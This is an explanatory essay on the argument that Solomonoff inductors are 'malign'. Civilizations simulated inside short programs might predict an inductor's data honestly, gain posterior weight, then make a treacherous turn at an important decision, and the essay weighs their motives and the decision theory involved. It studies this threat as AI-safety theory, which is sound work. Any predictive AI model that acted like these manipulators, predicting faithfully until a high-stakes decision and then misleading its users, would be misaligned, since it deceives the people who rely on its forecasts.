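# Why civilizations in other computable universes would bother to influence Solomonoff inductors

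## What is a Solomonoff inductor, and how could another universe affect it?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealized method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe it as a combination of Bayesian reasoning and a theory of information based on computer programs. Every possible program counts as a hypothesis about the source of the data. The method gives shorter programs a higher initial probability, discards programs whose output contradicts the data, and averages the predictions of the rest, weighted by their probability. It assumes only that some computation produces the data, so theorists treat it as a standard of ideal inference.

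In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that this ideal has a strange defect. Some of the programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may arise in some of those universes. The inhabitants could work out that a program outputs certain states of their world. They could then arrange those states to match data that somebody in another universe is trying to predict, and so influence the predictions. The argument holds only if some of them would want to do this even though they would never meet the people they influenced or learn whether the plan had worked.

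### The universal prior

Take a programming language in which every program is a string of zeros and ones, and imagine writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program three bits long comes up one time in eight, and a particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, assigns to a data sequence x the probability that a program written in this way prints something that begins with x:

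M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Once a program has printed x, the sum excludes longer programs that only add bits to the end of it, so nothing is counted twice. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines the prior in this coin-tossing form and derives from it that hypotheses with short descriptions get exponentially more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so it is convenient to measure weight in bits too. One bit is a factor of two, ten bits are a factor of about a thousand, and twenty bits about a million.

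Rathmanner and Hutter see two old maxims in the formula. The sum includes every program that fits the observations, in line with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits. Shorter programs get more weight, which matches William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest theory.

The definition ignores running time, so a short program that runs for a trillion years before it prints anything has as much weight as an equally short program that finishes at once. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. A universe whose laws take fifty bits to write in one language may take several hundred in another, so each language gives its own universal prior, and these priors favour different universes. No computer can carry out the full sum for any of them, so a real system could only approximate the prior or reason about it.

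### Prediction as conditioning

An inductor is a system that predicts its data by conditioning the universal prior, or something close to it, on what it has seen. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a small case. Someone has seen 0101 and wants to know the next bit. The prior supplies a probability for 01010 and another for 01011, and scaling the two so that they add up to one gives the chances of a 0 and of a 1. In general,

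P(next bit is 1, given x) = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

A program that gets even one bit of x wrong contributes to neither term, so the prediction depends only on how the remaining weight divides between programs that print 0 next and those that print 1 next.

Suppose that only two programs with significant weight have reproduced all the data so far, one 500 bits long and the other 510. The shorter prints 0 next and the longer prints 1. Their weights are 2^(−500) and 2^(−510), and the prediction depends only on their ratio, which is 2^10, or 1024 to 1. The inductor therefore gives 0 a probability of 1024/1025, about 99.9%. The *posterior share* of a program or group of programs is the fraction of an inductor's belief that rests on it after the inductor has seen its data. The 500-bit program's posterior share here is about 99.9%.

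The odds would still be 1024 to 1 after another million bits that both programs predicted correctly. They change only when the programs disagree, because the next bit then rules one of them out. If that bit is 1, the short program is ruled out and the 510-bit program is left with all the weight. Many longer programs can also together match a shorter one. If 1024 different 510-bit programs all printed 1, their combined weight would equal the short program's.

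According to *A Technical Introduction*, the predictions of Solomonoff induction converge to perfect ones over a long enough history, even if an adversary chose the program behind the data to make the task hard. The example shows roughly why. The true program has some weight from the start, never errs, and gains weight whenever a rival is eliminated. But this guarantee limits how much error can accumulate, not when the errors occur. An inductor that makes one mistake in a billion predictions does extremely well by this standard, even if somebody has staked everything on the prediction it gets wrong.

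### Universes inside programs

Suppose the data now come from a camera. The *intended model* is the program that reproduces the data by describing their real source, with no outside party involved. It would run the laws of physics from the beginning of the universe, then specify the planet, the device, and how the device turns light into bits. The laws may be short, but the description needed to locate the camera is long, because a universe contains an enormous number of places and nothing in fundamental physics singles out a camera.

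Since running time doesn't count against a program, programs that simulate other universes can be short too, and we can assume two things about them. First, life arises in some of these universes. Xu guesses that a program of about 16 bytes could produce a civilization in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Second, such a program needs little code to specify an *output channel*, the part of the simulated universe whose states it prints as its predictions. The rule could be as simple as reading one cell at regular intervals.

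The inhabitants can influence the prior through the channel. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. Anyone who could put the iron there and remove it would control what the program prints. No signal leaves the universe, and nobody outside has to run the program. The universal prior depends on what every program prints, so it depends on what people do with the iron. Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of dependence gives anyone a reason to act.

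The iron channel takes so many words to describe that it would carry almost no weight. A civilization that wanted influence would look for simpler channels. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life, it might take control of the region near the cells that were alive at the start, since a program needs little code to point to those cells. It could also write on many channels at once.

A civilization that uses its channels to change what inductors in other universes predict is a *manipulator*. It must first predict an inductor's data correctly, because arbitrary bits would contradict the camera almost immediately. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes Christiano's description of this stage, which he calls "getting our foot in the door". The manipulators search the universes they care about for places where someone bases important decisions on the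 universal prior. They pick one at random, with more important places more likely to be chosen, and work out, probably by simulation, what data the inductor there will observe. Then they write those data to their channel.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of an inductor that would attract such attention. People give the inductor bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones. Those bits will be supplied by a person who first spends a year thinking in a sealed room, so by predicting them, people get the results of that thinking in advance. If manipulators have 99.9% of the posterior when the inductor makes this prediction, people will read whatever the manipulators chose to write.

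This second stage is called the *treacherous turn*. The manipulators' programs predict correctly until a decision that matters, then give the prediction that serves the manipulators. This uses up the influence they exploit, because when the real bits differ from the forecast, the programs drop out, as the short program did in the example above. Christiano described civilizations using up their weight in the prior to extract influence, and he suspected that a few would "play it straight" and keep predicting accurately forever.

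Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then misleads need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly, because it doesn't have to describe the deception. The program contains a universe and a channel, and the inhabitants' decisions about what to write add nothing to its length. The program also doesn't need to spell out our world for its inhabitants to simulate it. When a reader raised the worry about length, Christiano answered that any simulation of our universe includes the Earth in 1997, but the shortest program for the universe isn't necessarily longer than the shortest program for the Earth in that year.

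### The anthropic update

The manipulators need more than a short program to get ahead. They have a vast number of data sequences to choose from, and they do not know which one a given inductor is predicting. If they spread their effort evenly over N sequences, each gets 1/N of their weight, which is equivalent to adding log₂ N bits to their program. If they chose blindly among all the places in all the universes that programs describe, they would need about as many bits to hit on our camera as the intended model needs to point to it. They would also need bits to specify their own universe and channel, so they would always lose to the intended model.

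The *anthropic update* is the advantage that manipulators get by copying only data seen by inductors that face important decisions and whose prior favours the manipulators' universe. Other sequences are of no use to them, and leaving those out frees weight for the ones they keep. In Christiano's illustration, if one sequence in a quadrillion is important to influence, the restriction saves log₂ of a quadrillion, or about 50 bits.

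As an illustration with invented figures, say the intended model of the camera takes 510 bits, and the manipulators' universe and channel take 40. If the manipulators chose their target blindly, that choice would add another 510 bits, for a total of 550. The anthropic update removes 50, leaving 500. These are the same two lengths as in the earlier example, but the shorter program now belongs to the manipulators, and the inductor favors it by 1024 to 1. The manipulators win whenever the anthropic update saves more bits than are added by their universe, their channel and the chance that a civilization in their position makes no attempt.

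Nobody has good values for these quantities. Xu suggests that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given civilization, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save between 30 and 40 bits, well short of the 128 bits in Xu's own 16-byte universe. The argument therefore depends on a further and much larger saving, which comes from how little of the data in any universe ever reaches an inductor. Xu estimates that it takes a million bytes or more to identify an important decision made with a particular version of the universal prior, but concedes that the reasoning behind this figure may be backwards. If the true figure is anywhere close, a universe of 16 bytes, or even 1,000, is very small by comparison.

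According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the intended model does not get the same saving because of how the prior is built. Solomonoff induction does not account for the inductor being part of the world, running on a computer inside it, so it does not favour hypotheses on which the data are the sort that an inductor would see. The manipulators take this into account themselves. The post presents this as some support for Christiano's argument, but still expresses many reservations about it.

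A program could also make the restriction without a civilization, by scanning universes for important predictions and printing the data relevant to them. It would get the saving without any treacherous turn. Christiano expects this program to be longer than the manipulators' program, because its code would have to define the universal prior and what makes a decision important, while a civilization works out both for itself. The opposing view is that a simple idea should have a simple program, and that civilizations are a roundabout way of arriving at it. Neither side has a calculation that settles this.

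### How it looks from inside

Some years after the original post, Christiano retold the argument from the manipulators' point of view because he thought his first version had confused people. He did not present the story as realistic.

Suppose a civilization lives for a very long time, spreads through its universe and completes its physics. It discovers that the laws are extremely simple in one particular model of computation. Perhaps a Turing machine with 22 states, a tiny device that reads and writes symbols on tapes, describes all of them. By then the civilization has also simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations and compared their intellectual histories, so it knows which models of computation they invent and which they use to define universal priors. Say one civilization in a million invents something equivalent to Turing machines.

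The discovery strikes the inhabitants as odd, because Turing machines seem to them more like a by-product of how computer science tends to develop than a deep or natural kind of simplicity. A universe that is tiny by this measure seems much more like something found while defining a universal prior than the kind of world they would expect to exist in its own right. Other simple structures could give rise to the same physics, so the clue is not decisive. But the inhabitants had already wondered whether they exist chiefly in the thoughts of someone reasoning about Solomonoff induction, in a universe that matters more than theirs, and they now take that possibility more seriously.

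They set aside a very small part of their resources, which in Christiano's telling still amounts to a billion billion years of work. They use part of it to study inductors whose priors favour their universe, including what the civilizations that build them are like, what decisions those civilizations face, and how they define the prior and connect it to their sensors. They devote another part to channels. They can't control most possible channels, often because the program would have begun printing long before anyone was there to intervene. A few remain open, either because they print only under conditions that have never occurred naturally but that the civilization can create, or because they begin printing only at extremely late times.

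Then they choose what to write. In effect, they sample civilizations, take the data those civilizations give their inductors, and weight each sequence by how probable their own universe is under that inductor's prior and by how much they would value corrupting its output. With enough computing power, they could do this literally, by simulation. Christiano thinks it more likely that they could not, and that making the choice would be a scientific project lasting billions of years.

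Finally, the inhabitants write by producing high-energy events that never occur in nature, in case a program prints a bit when one happens. They also build structures large enough for some other reading rule to pick out, hold a field at one point in space to a chosen series of values, or build enormous numbers of cameras. Any single channel is probably the wrong one. Christiano replies that a randomly chosen program is also very unlikely to read the pixels of one particular camera on Earth, and that a civilization trying to be read has far better odds of being read than a camera whose builders never thought about it. The inhabitants continue indefinitely without any sign that an inductor has given weight to what they wrote.

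All of this assumes that such a civilization would want to influence the inductor. Christiano considers the numerical comparison between manipulators and cameras nearly settled, and called it "a blow-out" in the discussion that followed his story. His main uncertainty about the broader question was whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to try. He added that the answer may depend on what the inductor is like and how much time it has to reason, because these determine whether its predictions are tied closely enough to the civilization's decisions to give the civilization a reason to act.

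## What would a civilization gain, and which values would make it want that?

Manipulators value the bits they write to a channel only because those bits raise the probability that an inductor gives to one continuation of its data. People who trust the inductor then make a different decision, which changes how somebody uses matter, energy or computing power in the inductor's universe. The manipulators gain whatever they value in that change in how resources are used.

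### From a bit to a share of another universe

Suppose the person in the earlier example, who spends a year thinking in a sealed room, has been asked to write a computer program. The people outside use an inductor to read the result in advance and plan to run whatever text it predicts. Manipulators who hold 99.9% of the posterior write a program that serves them. If the people outside sample a text from the inductor's probabilities, they get the manipulators' program 99.9% of the time. If there is an even chance that they run it without noticing anything wrong, and it then comes to direct 1% of a galaxy, the manipulators' expected gain is 0.999 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about half a percent of a galaxy.

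How much this gain is worth to the manipulators depends on how much they care about galaxies there. If they care about a galaxy there a tenth as much as one at home, the gain is worth about 0.05% of a home galaxy. If they don't care about it at all, the gain is worth nothing to them, even if the earlier steps went well.

The middle steps depend on the kind of decision. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argued that enough data would remove the problem, since manipulators cannot use their influence without losing it. Christiano replied that manipulators only need there to be some important decisions on which nobody gets feedback, and to be able to recognize them. They can predict honestly everywhere else. He agreed that the danger would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. In the sealed room, feedback fails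 if people act on the forecast and never let the person write, because no real text arrives to contradict it.

Xu's first example of a valuable decision is "what program should be written and executed next?" He calls it contrived, but it is a good target because manipulators who choose the program can give it their own values, which it will keep pursuing after the decision is made.

The manipulators could also write a program that simulates them in the new universe, which Xu describes as breaking into our universe. This program might be shorter than one would expect, because a program that runs the laws of their universe is short in the inductor's language. They would only have to add instructions for finding them inside the simulation and connecting them to something outside it. They could then act in the new universe directly instead of through predictions.

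The largest gain in Xu's post comes from a desperate plan that he attributes to Christiano. If humanity were about to lose control of its future and had no time to work out what it wants, it might use the universal prior to construct a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and use that function to decide everything that happens afterwards. Every civilization that cares about our universe would want to influence the choice of function. Xu expects the resulting function to represent the values of some simulated universe, perhaps with a fraction of human values included if the civilizations bargain. Nobody could correct the error later, because all later decisions would be based on the function.

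Influence might also compound, because manipulators who take over a universe can use its channels as well as their own to influence more inductors. Xu thinks this effect could be strong or nonexistent. A complicated universe adds very little to the influence of a civilization whose own universe is already simple.

### Values that make the gain count

In the discussion of his story, Christiano described the manipulators as people who care about something such as human flourishing. They believe their control over the prior lets them bring about more of it in another universe where somebody is consulting that prior. They compare the flourishing they expect there with what they give up at home, and use their resources in whichever way produces the most.

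Of all the values considered here, those that give the strongest motive don't depend on location and have no diminishing returns. A happy life, for example, counts the same in any universe, and the trillionth such life adds as much as the first. Once a civilization with these values is using every star it can reach, it can get more of what it wants only by using those stars better or by influencing what happens elsewhere. It also accepts long odds, because it values a one-in-a-million chance of a million galaxies as much as one galaxy for certain.

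Some people already reason this way on humanity's behalf. Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, began from total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains. A total utilitarian may be disappointed that our universe doesn't have more unused resources, because a larger universe might support vastly more lives, or even an infinite amount of computation. Dai therefore suggested that a superintelligence descended from us could use a fraction of our resources to search for bigger or richer universes whose outcomes depend on our decisions, and then work out what we should do to improve them.

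The essay lists several ways we might reach other universes. If a universe simulates ours, our descendants might be able to exploit a flaw in its computer or in its inhabitants' psychology. The simulators might also release us out of altruism, or because they want company. And some universes might contain oracles, devices that answer questions no ordinary computer can settle. If the answer to one of those questions depends on what we decide, we can influence that universe even if nobody there simulates us. An exact Solomonoff inductor would be an oracle, since no ordinary computer can carry out its sum. Its owner would live in a universe that permits more computation than ours, and that may be the kind of richer world a total utilitarian would want to reach.

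Dai presents this search as a source of hope for humanity, though to the oracle's owners it could look exactly like manipulation. The essay is therefore some evidence that intelligent beings can come to want this through ordinary moral reasoning. It is weaker evidence about civilizations in general, since few people hold these values so purely. One admiring reviewer thought that nobody with a twenty-first-century human brain should try to act on the idea.

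Dai was unsure whether the reasoning is a form of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for a small payment. A large enough reward, multiplied by even a small probability, seems to justify paying, which looks absurd. Dai thought the resemblance was too loose to settle the matter, and recommended only that we put ourselves in a position to find out what is right. The puzzle is harder for the manipulators because they have to decide whether to act. If a mature civilization concluded that extremely large but unlikely rewards should not guide its choices, it could lose much of this motive.

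A civilization could also want to influence the inductor because it believes the inductor's universe is more fundamental or more meaningful than its own. The inhabitants in Christiano's story come to suspect this. If they are right, what they change in that universe matters much more than what they give up at home. This belief could strongly motivate even people who would otherwise be content with what they have.

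Merely suspecting that the inductor's universe matters more than home is a weaker reason to influence it than it may seem. Suppose a civilization thinks the inductor's universe is equally likely to matter 100 times as much as home or one hundredth as much. In units of home's value, the inductor's universe is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.01 on average, or about 50. In units of the value of the inductor's universe, home is also worth about 50. The choice of unit alone determines which universe the civilization should sacrifice for the other. To get a usable answer, it needs a common unit for both possibilities, which it can't get from its observations.

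People who suspect that they exist mainly in somebody else's calculations might instead act as though they don't, because more depends on them if the suspicion is false. Their decisions may then settle the fate of everything in a real universe. This reasoning loses its force when the calculation is guiding an important decision, since a great deal then depends on them either way.

Another motive is survival. A civilization whose universe is running out of usable energy has little to lose by trying, and its members may regard a faithful copy elsewhere as a continuation of themselves. In the discussion of Christiano's story, a sceptical commenter considered beings who want their output to persuade decision-makers to run code that recreates them. He thought they would have very little ability to do this, but did not question that they might want it. This wish is easier to satisfy than a desire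 for unlimited flourishing, because they might want only one secure copy with enough energy to live on, and not the rest of the galaxy. People who think a copy of them would be somebody else would not survive, by their own standards, through such a plan, so it would give them nothing.

Other civilizations might want to improve foreign worlds without gaining territory there. The same commenter imagined beings who want decision-makers elsewhere to believe that virtue is rewarded. Manipulators who hate suffering might choose inductors in worlds with a lot of it and try to change what people there do. How strongly they are motivated depends on how much better they think they could do than the inductor's owners. If they only want the owners to get what the owners want, the most helpful thing they can write is usually the correct prediction.

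Finally, some civilizations might value good prediction for its own sake. Xu uses them to explain what could happen with unimportant decisions, where nobody has a reason to compete over resources. Civilizations that enjoy predicting would still concentrate on the versions of the prior that favour them, and in the long run they might predict such data better than any other program. He is unsure whether this would do harm. One worry is that they would interfere with our universe to make it more predictable. Xu warns that guesses about what simulated beings might prefer are much less reliable than the claim that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources.

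### Values that give no reason to try

Many familiar values are local. A civilization that cares only about its own descendants, the beauty of its planets or the continuation of its traditions gains nothing when somebody in another universe makes a different decision. Other values are local in a less obvious way, because they count only what physically exists. People who hold them may regard a universe described by a program as mathematics that contains nobody unless someone runs it. With no evidence that anybody exists outside their own world, they would put the chance of a real gain close to zero.

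Satiable values can also fail to motivate influence over other universes, because a civilization may be able to satisfy them at home. If it wants a trillion happy lives and can support them in its own universe, more resources elsewhere add nothing. An upper limit doesn't always remove the motive, though. If a civilization measures success by the fraction of all worlds that contain happy lives, filling a single universe leaves it far below the maximum of one, so it still has a reason to seek influence in others.

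Time limits work in a similar way, since people who want results within a thousand years will not begin a scientific project that lasts for billions. People who instead give later events gradually less weight also have to decide when the gain occurs. Two universes have no common timeline, so the inductor's decision is neither before nor after any event in their own universe. They could treat the benefit as occurring when they write the bits, which would greatly reduce its value if they do so in the distant future.

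A rule against deception forbids the treacherous turn but allows accurate prediction. A civilization that strictly followed this rule could still copy the inductor's data and never depart from it, which is roughly what Christiano meant by playing it straight. But if a civilization treats deception as only one drawback among others, a prize the size of a galaxy could outweigh it. Its inhabitants might also think they owe honesty only to members of their own society, or to people who have agreed to be honest with them.

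The members of a civilization need not agree. A group with unlimited, location-indifferent values might control a thousandth of the resources and spend some of them on influencing an inductor while everyone else ignores it. Whether the rest would allow that depends on how the civilization is governed. A society that regards the plan as fraud could forbid it even if many members stood to gain.

### How to weigh one universe against another

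Anyone who cares about all universes has trouble adding up the value in them. Planting an apple tree seems good, but if there are already infinitely many apple trees, the total stays the same. Or imagine infinitely many houses, each with three happy people and one unhappy person. This seems better than three unhappy people and one happy person in every house. Yet moving people around could turn one arrangement into the other, because both have infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people. To compare outcomes, a civilization needs to give different worlds different weights, so that the total stays finite.

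The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed using simplicity as the weight, and illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. Creatures in a simulated Game of Life have invented a device that could destroy their world. The researchers make the simulation secret and later cancel it. One speaker still hopes the creatures survive, although nobody will run the program and she will never learn what happens. When she hears that the simulation's rules take millions of bits to describe, she still hopes so, but much less.

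Garrabrant believes that every mathematically possible world is part of an infinite multiverse and that all of them exist equally. The weights he gives them express only how much he cares about each one. This leads to the same decisions as believing that simple worlds are more probable, because a world's weight affects a choice in the same way whether it represents probability or concern. On this view, the manipulators can reasonably care about a result they can't see. They have a preference about what a certain piece of mathematics contains, and satisfying it doesn't require them to learn the answer.

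Dai, in discussion with Garrabrant, reached the same weighting by trying to be fair to everyone. We can treat each infinite string of zeros and ones as a program and divide our concern equally between the strings that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1, then divide each half equally by the second bit, and so on. A universe whose program is ℓ bits long appears in every string that starts with those ℓ bits, so it receives 2^(−ℓ) of the total, which is the coin-tossing formula for the universal prior. Simple universes get more concern because more strings describe them, even though no string is favoured over another.

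Not everyone finds this convincing. Benya (2014) replied to Garrabrant in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, a title that expresses a common reaction. Another reader objected that it makes little sense to care less about people because they live under uglier laws of physics. One could also accept that the weights are a matter of choice but see nothing special about simplicity. A civilization might care most about the universes that are most dramatic, most beautiful, or worst to live in. It could give half its concern to the universe that ranks highest, a quarter to the next, and so on, and the total would still be finite.

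A finite weighting limits how much any one universe can count, so the places within a very large universe have to share a fixed amount. Manipulators who capture an enormous universe then gain no more than those who capture a small universe of equal weight. This is a serious objection to Dai's reason for preferring richer worlds, which works best if value grows with the number of inhabitants. People who value universes that way still have a reason to prefer enormous ones, but they also face the infinite totals that made a weighting necessary.

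Dividing a universe's weight among the places in it can also give civilizations a strange incentive. If simplicity decides the shares, a place that is easier to describe gets more weight. A civilization could increase its own importance by building the largest golden obelisk, since "next to the largest obelisk" is a short description. Others would then build larger ones. Critics take this as a sign that something is wrong with the weighting, and one response is to declare that such tricks do not count. A civilization that accepted that they do count would have a reason to make itself easy for short programs to locate, even if it had never heard of an inductor. This work would overlap heavily with building output channels.

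### Does weighting by simplicity undercut the motive?

Weighting universes by simplicity seems at first to remove the motive for influencing an inductor. The civilizations best placed to do so live in universes with very short programs, and most of their targets live in universes with longer ones. In the invented example, the manipulators' universe and channel took 40 bits. Suppose the universe accounts for 30 of those bits, and the inductor's universe takes 110, excluding the long description needed to locate the camera. If the manipulators measure simplicity in the inductor's language, they give their own universe 2^80 times as much weight as the inductor's, or more than 10^24 times. For a civilization with 10^22 stars, capturing the inductor's whole universe would be worth less than a hundredth of a star at home.

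The result changes if there are enough targets. Suppose a program written by coin tosses has about one chance in a thousand, or 2^(−10), of describing a universe that contains an inductor worth corrupting. If each of these universes takes 110 bits to describe, each has a weight of 2^(−110), and there are about 2^100 of them. Their combined weight is then 2^(−10), about a million times the 2^(−30) weight of the manipulators' home universe.

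A similar calculation determines whether the manipulators can succeed. The anthropic update in the example saved 50 bits, so all the data sequences worth corrupting have a combined weight of 2^(−50). The manipulators' channel has a weight of 2^(−40), which is larger, so the manipulators won. In general, according to Christiano, if a program is more likely to pick out a channel that manipulators control than an important prediction, the manipulators control every important prediction. Otherwise they might take over a few, but probably only a tiny fraction.

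The motive survives this condition because the prize is what happens across a universe after the decision. The manipulators can take every target only if the target sequences weigh less than their channel, which cannot weigh more than their home universe. If the sequences were the prize, a civilization that weights by simplicity would have the least to win when it was most successful. But the sequences weigh so little because each needs hundreds of bits to locate one camera, and the universe around the camera doesn't need those bits. In the example, the sequences together weigh 2^(−50), the home universe 2^(−30), and the target universes 2^(−10), so the manipulators can expect to win a prize that outweighs their home.

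With other figures they might win something they barely want. Write W for the combined weight of the target universes and H for the weight of home. Let g be the fraction of the targets' value that the manipulators expect to win, and c the fraction of home's value that they give up. The attempt is worthwhile when

W × g > H × c

Suppose W is 2^(−35), or 1/32 of H. Even if the manipulators won everything, they should spend no more than about 3% of what they have at home. That would still allow the attempt in Christiano's story, where the inhabitants set aside a very small part of their resources. If W were 2^(−49), the limit would be about two parts in a million. Nobody has a good estimate of W, so simplicity weighting could leave the motive overwhelming or reduce it to almost nothing.

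All these figures assume that the manipulators measure simplicity in the inductor's language, but they may not. The inhabitants in Christiano's story find that language unnatural and might prefer a different measure. If their own universe takes 200 bits by that measure and the inductor's takes 150, the inductor's universe counts 2^50 times as much as theirs. A single target would then justify a great sacrifice. The weighting therefore weakens the motive most when the manipulators share the inductor's measure of simplicity. The more surprised they are by how simple that measure makes their own universe, the less reason they have to share it.

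Adding up the targets also assumes that a civilization is entitled to treat the choices of other versions of itself as depending on its own. A program can use its later bits to settle chance events, so a short set of laws may produce many versions of the same civilization with slightly different histories. If each version picks one target at random, together they can cover the 2^100 universes, but each aims at only one. The sum measures what the whole group gains when every version follows the plan, so a single version can count it as the result of its own choice only if that assumption holds.

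## Is the influence causal, logical or acausal?

Nothing that manipulators write on a channel physically reaches the inductor. If the inductor's prediction still depends on what they write, something on the inductor's side must create the link. A machine there may run their universe as a program, or the inductor may compute what they would do without running anything. Whether such a link gives the manipulators a reason to write depends on a dispute about rational choice that philosophers have pursued since 1969, largely by debating Newcomb's problem.

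### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced the puzzle in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" (1969) and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one with $1,000 inside and an opaque one, and may take both or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The player knows all this, and nothing the player does now can change what the boxes contain.

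Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Players who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, while those who take both win $11,000. But whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Nozick reported that people divide almost evenly between the two choices, and that almost everyone finds their own answer obvious.

*Evidential decision theory*, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), rates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one performs it:

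V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome), summed over the possible outcomes

In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so an evidential reasoner takes only that box. The predictor just needs to be more than 50.05% accurate, because the choice then shifts the probability of the million by more than one in a thousand, and the sure $1,000 is only a thousandth of the prize.

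*Causal decision theory* rates an act by what it would cause, and holds fixed everything the act cannot affect. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978), and David Lewis gave another version in "Causal Decision Theory" (1981). In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner takes both boxes. Defenders of the theory admit that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the predictor is rewarding irrational people.

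Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third approach in "Functional Decision Theory" (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in several places, or that somebody may reason about, and ask which output would have the best results everywhere. An accurate predictor has presumably worked through something like the player's own procedure. If that procedure outputs "one box", the forecast will be "one box" too, so a functional reasoner takes one box. Wei Dai had proposed a closely related theory, *updateless decision theory*, in the 2009 post "Towards a New Decision Theory". An updateless reasoner picks the policy that looks best from a standpoint before any observations, then follows it whatever it observes.

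Evidential and functional reasoners agree about the boxes but can disagree in other cases. Suppose a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Deciding to smoke is evidence of having the gene, so a simple evidential reasoner abstains. A functional reasoner smokes, because the gene causes cancer without anyone modelling the smoker's reasoning. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that people who notice a craving already have that evidence, and that giving in to the craving adds no more.

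A choice has *acausal influence* on a distant outcome when the outcome depends on the choice through correlation or shared logic, not through a physical signal. Evidential reasoners count all such influence, functional reasoners count only influence through shared logic, and causal reasoners count none.

### When the inductor runs every program

The most literal inductor is a machine that runs every program and compares the output with its data. It could exist only in a universe that permits more computation than ours. Christiano suggested a universe with reflective oracles, which are idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracles. He said that in such a universe one could talk literally about simulations.

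One of the inductor's programs simulates the manipulators' universe, including a complete copy of their civilization deciding whether to write. What the copy writes determines the program's output through ordinary physical steps inside the machine. The copy has the same evidence as the civilization would have anywhere else, so anyone in that position must allow for some chance of being the copy.

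Suppose, for illustration, that writing uses up 1 unit of value and gains 1,000 units if the writer is inside the machine. Even a causal reasoner will then write if the probability *s* it assigns to being inside is above 0.1%, because 1,000 × *s* is then more than 1.

There is no agreed method for setting *s*. The civilization could count the copies of itself in every world, weight the worlds by simplicity, or start from an estimate of how often anybody builds such a machine. The sceptical commenter who debated Christiano's story thought that our universe has no reader, and that we exist for some reason other than being useful to whoever might be simulating us. People that confident will set *s* very low, though the threshold in the example is also low.

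A causal reasoner also has to consider how much one copy can do alone. Many programs contain the same universe but take their output from it in different ways, so a machine that runs every program runs the same civilization many times. In Christiano's account, the inhabitants live in infinitely many programs and do not care which one is "theirs". They want to raise the combined weight of every program that prints the right sequence, but each copy physically controls only the program it is in.

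Suppose there are 1,024 such programs, each with a copy of the civilization and the same weight as the intended model. If *n* of them write the desired sequence, their combined posterior share is *n*/(*n* + 1). A copy that expects no others to write can raise the share from zero to one half, which is worth 500 units. A copy that expects all the others to write can add less than one part in a million, which is worth about a thousandth of a unit, too little to justify writing. Writing is worthwhile for at most 31 copies, because the 31st adds 1/992 to the share, which is just enough, and the 32nd would add only 1/1,056.

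The copies are alike, so they can't choose 31 of themselves to write. But each can write with a probability of about 3%, using chance events that come out differently in different programs. The manipulators then get about 97% of the posterior on average. Evidential and functional reasoners who look for the best probability for all the copies together arrive at the same probability, provided that the copies share a goal and each counts the others' effort as well as its own. So when somebody actually runs the programs, a civilization's choice of decision theory makes little difference. The value of *s* matters much more to a causal reasoner.

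The same commenter pointed to a motive against manipulation. A machine of this kind discards programs that contradict its data. Inhabitants of a program who think they exist only because their output has matched so far would want it to keep matching, and would see a treacherous turn as suicide. He expected people who want the simulation to continue to far outnumber those who would end it for a gamble on another world. He estimated that 31 of every 32 civilizations that try to influence their output would do so to survive.

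Christiano thought such inhabitants would be making a metaphysical mistake. If they live in infinitely many programs, as he holds, ending one does not end them. Their fear also makes sense only if a machine is running them, and his argument doesn't require one.

### When the inductor only reasons about them

Christiano imagined a system that reasons abstractly about the universal prior and acts on its best guess, much as a mathematician can draw conclusions about an infinite sum without adding up the terms. Nobody runs the manipulators' program. Their civilization is, in his words, "being imagined or reasoned about", so its members have no chance of being copies inside a machine.

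This puts the manipulators in Newcomb's problem, with the inductor as the predictor. With the same invented figures, the manipulators lose 1 by writing and gain 1,000 if the inductor's reasoning leads it to expect that they write. They gain the 1,000 even if that expectation is wrong, because the expectation itself changes the prediction.

| | The inductor expects them to write | The inductor does not expect it |
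|---|---|---|
| They write | 999 | −1 |
| They do not write | 1,000 | 0 |

Causal reasoners find that not writing is better by 1 in each column. They can't causally affect which column they are in, so they do nothing. This is true however skilled the inductor is. An inductor that reasons well would work out that causal reasoners do nothing, and their programs would not influence its prediction.

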